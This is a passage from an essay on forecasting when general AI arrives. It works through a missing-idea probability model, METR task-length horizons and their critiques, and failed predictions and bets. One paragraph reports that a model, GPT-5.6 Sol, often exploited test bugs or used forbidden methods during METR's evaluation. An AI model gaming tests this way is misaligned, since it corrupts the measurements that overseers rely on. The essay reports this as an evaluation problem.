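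On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone objected that AI progress has stalled for decades before and that there is no guarantee it won't stall again. Byrnes agreed that there is no guarantee but called that "the wrong threshold" for deciding whether to prepare.

### One missing idea

An example with invented numbers shows how much the wait matters. Suppose a forecaster would give general AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years if present methods are enough. If they aren't, it arrives only when someone finds one missing idea, which has a 15% chance of happening each year. The chance of finding it within five years is 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. With q as the probability that the deflationary reading is right and h as the yearly chance of finding the idea, the forecast is

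$$P = 0.8\,(1-q) + q\left[1-(1-h)^5\right]$$

At even odds (q = 0.5), this gives 0.40 + 0.28, so the forecast falls from 80% to 68%. Other assumptions lower it further:

| What is missing | Yearly chance for each idea | Found within five years | Forecast at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 15% | 56% | 68% |
| One idea | 3% | 14% | 47% |
| Two ideas, sought at the same time | 15% | 31% | 55% |
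| Two ideas, the second sought only after the first is found | 15% | 16% | 48% |
| Three ideas, sought at the same time | 15% | 17% | 49% |

At even odds, the forecast can't drop below 40%, because the forecaster still thinks present methods may be enough. Greater confidence in the deflationary reading lowers the forecast less than one might expect. At 90% confidence and a 15% yearly chance, it is still 58%. Reducing the yearly chance to 3% lowers it more, even for someone who gives the reading only even odds. But 3% a year compounds to 53% over 25 years, so even a slow search doesn't justify confidence that general AI is many decades away.

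The example assumes that the idea produces general AI as soon as someone finds it. If turning the idea into general AI took two years, only ideas found in the first three years would count, and the 68% would become 59%. Byrnes expects that going from an unimpressive new method to superintelligence would take two years at most. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects it to take longer, because weaker versions would come first and people would combine them with language models.

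### What the yearly chance depends on

Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to new breakthroughs, gives very different estimates depending on the starting date. Counting from the transformer, nine years ago, it gives a 36% chance of an equally important advance within five years, or a steady 8.5% a year. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, it gives 7%, or about 1.4% a year. A forecaster who prefers 15% a year therefore needs a reason to think the search for breakthroughs is going unusually fast.

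Abundant computing power is one possible reason. Astral Codex Ten argues that most of the time since the last big advance went into scaling up, and that a company could now give a new method enormous computing power almost at once. It also says that leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while language models keep improving. Chollet similarly complained in the 2024 interview with Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention away from everything else.

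If they are right, the yearly chance is low now but would rise after language models stopped improving, when companies would have money, computers and a strong reason to look for alternatives. Today's slow search would then be a poor guide to the pace of the search in those years.

AI may also speed up the search. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of the evidence had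 several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the yearly chance of finding one idea from 3% to 6% would raise the five-year chance from 14% to 27%. But faster progress with existing methods may not bring equally fast progress toward a new one. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

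### The length of tasks agents complete

Forecasters now most often extrapolate a curve of task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months, which Kwa and colleagues attributed to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

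According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

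METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Its main result, as reported by The Information and cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same pace and taken it to suggest a median of three years to general AI. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of computing budgets, but the slowdown had not appeared by November.

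A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. Models would reach it in about 20 months (mid-2028) at the present pace, or in early 2030 at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

The starting point is uncertain, though. In the January version of the task set, according to METR (2026), people had actually been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods:

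| How METR treats cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 16 months at the present pace. METR considered none of the three robust.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the starting point. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias the rerun did not test.

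Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the curve exaggerated progress while models were passing through the lower range. This can't explain recent growth, because o3 was already past that range.

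### What a memorization reading says about extending the curve

If models mostly apply stored methods, the horizon should keep growing where developers can supply plenty of practice tasks and check the answers, and more slowly where examples are scarce. Growth should slow on long projects, for example, because the web has millions of short worked solutions but few complete records of what someone did, and why, over six months.

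Some of METR's results fit this reading. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, as we'd expect if it had a suitable method for some tasks and none for others. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

But a work week is already far longer than most worked examples, and the growth in task length hasn't slowed. Repetition can't explain this, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work. A critic may be right that a week-long task is a chain of familiar short steps, with enough checking to recover from mistakes, but would then have to explain why the same approach would fail on a month-long task. METR also found similar exponential growth in other subjects, though from very different starting points.

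Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' own records to make a better case against extending the curve. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, METR-style horizons estimated from general capability scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out to about 12 minutes and Google's to about nine.

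Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. Some of the tasks that employees hand to agents may also be impossible. At the present pace, a constant 33-fold gap would delay any given level by only about 18 months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the date will slip further every year. But four months is a short time to establish a trend, especially as employees change what they delegate.

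The gap extends beyond research at AI companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Dated forecasts and bets

Several prominent forecasts of early general AI have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have general AI, which he defined as AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The company missed that deadline, although Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis eleven months later would probably have met his definition. Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series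 models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

Skeptics have more often been wrong about particular abilities. In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" couldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions by the following year. Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, but Astra nearly completed it in just over five months.

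People who take rapid progress seriously have underestimated it too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by year's end, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by November the figure was around 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks.

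These failures don't cancel out, because they concern different things. A person can be right that models will soon pass a given test and wrong that general AI will follow. Epoch AI makes this point about forecasts for 2025. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but someone can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. People may even dispute whether general AI has arrived, as they did after OpenAI announced Astra.

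A single miss is also weak evidence unless the forecaster was very confident. Suppose one of two forecasters has the right model, and we think each is equally likely to be the one who does. The first gives an event a 60% chance and the second gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability that the first has the right model should fall from 50% to about 31%. If the first had said 95%, that probability should fall to about 5%.

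The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is more informative because it has fixed terms and high stakes for the more confident side. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Someone concerned only with the money would need to be at least 91% confident to take Brundage's side.

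The bet has a year left. Its tasks include learning almost any new video game and turning published proofs into a form a computer can check, and AI now looks close to doing both. But three others are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, so Brundage needs at least one of those even if AI manages the other seven. The Riemann proof doesn't count as such a discovery, because the task requires little or no human involvement and Alpöge guided that work.

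In an old count on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters there also gave AI a 90% chance of being able to do the proof task before 2030. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if most of the abilities he doubted arrive on time.
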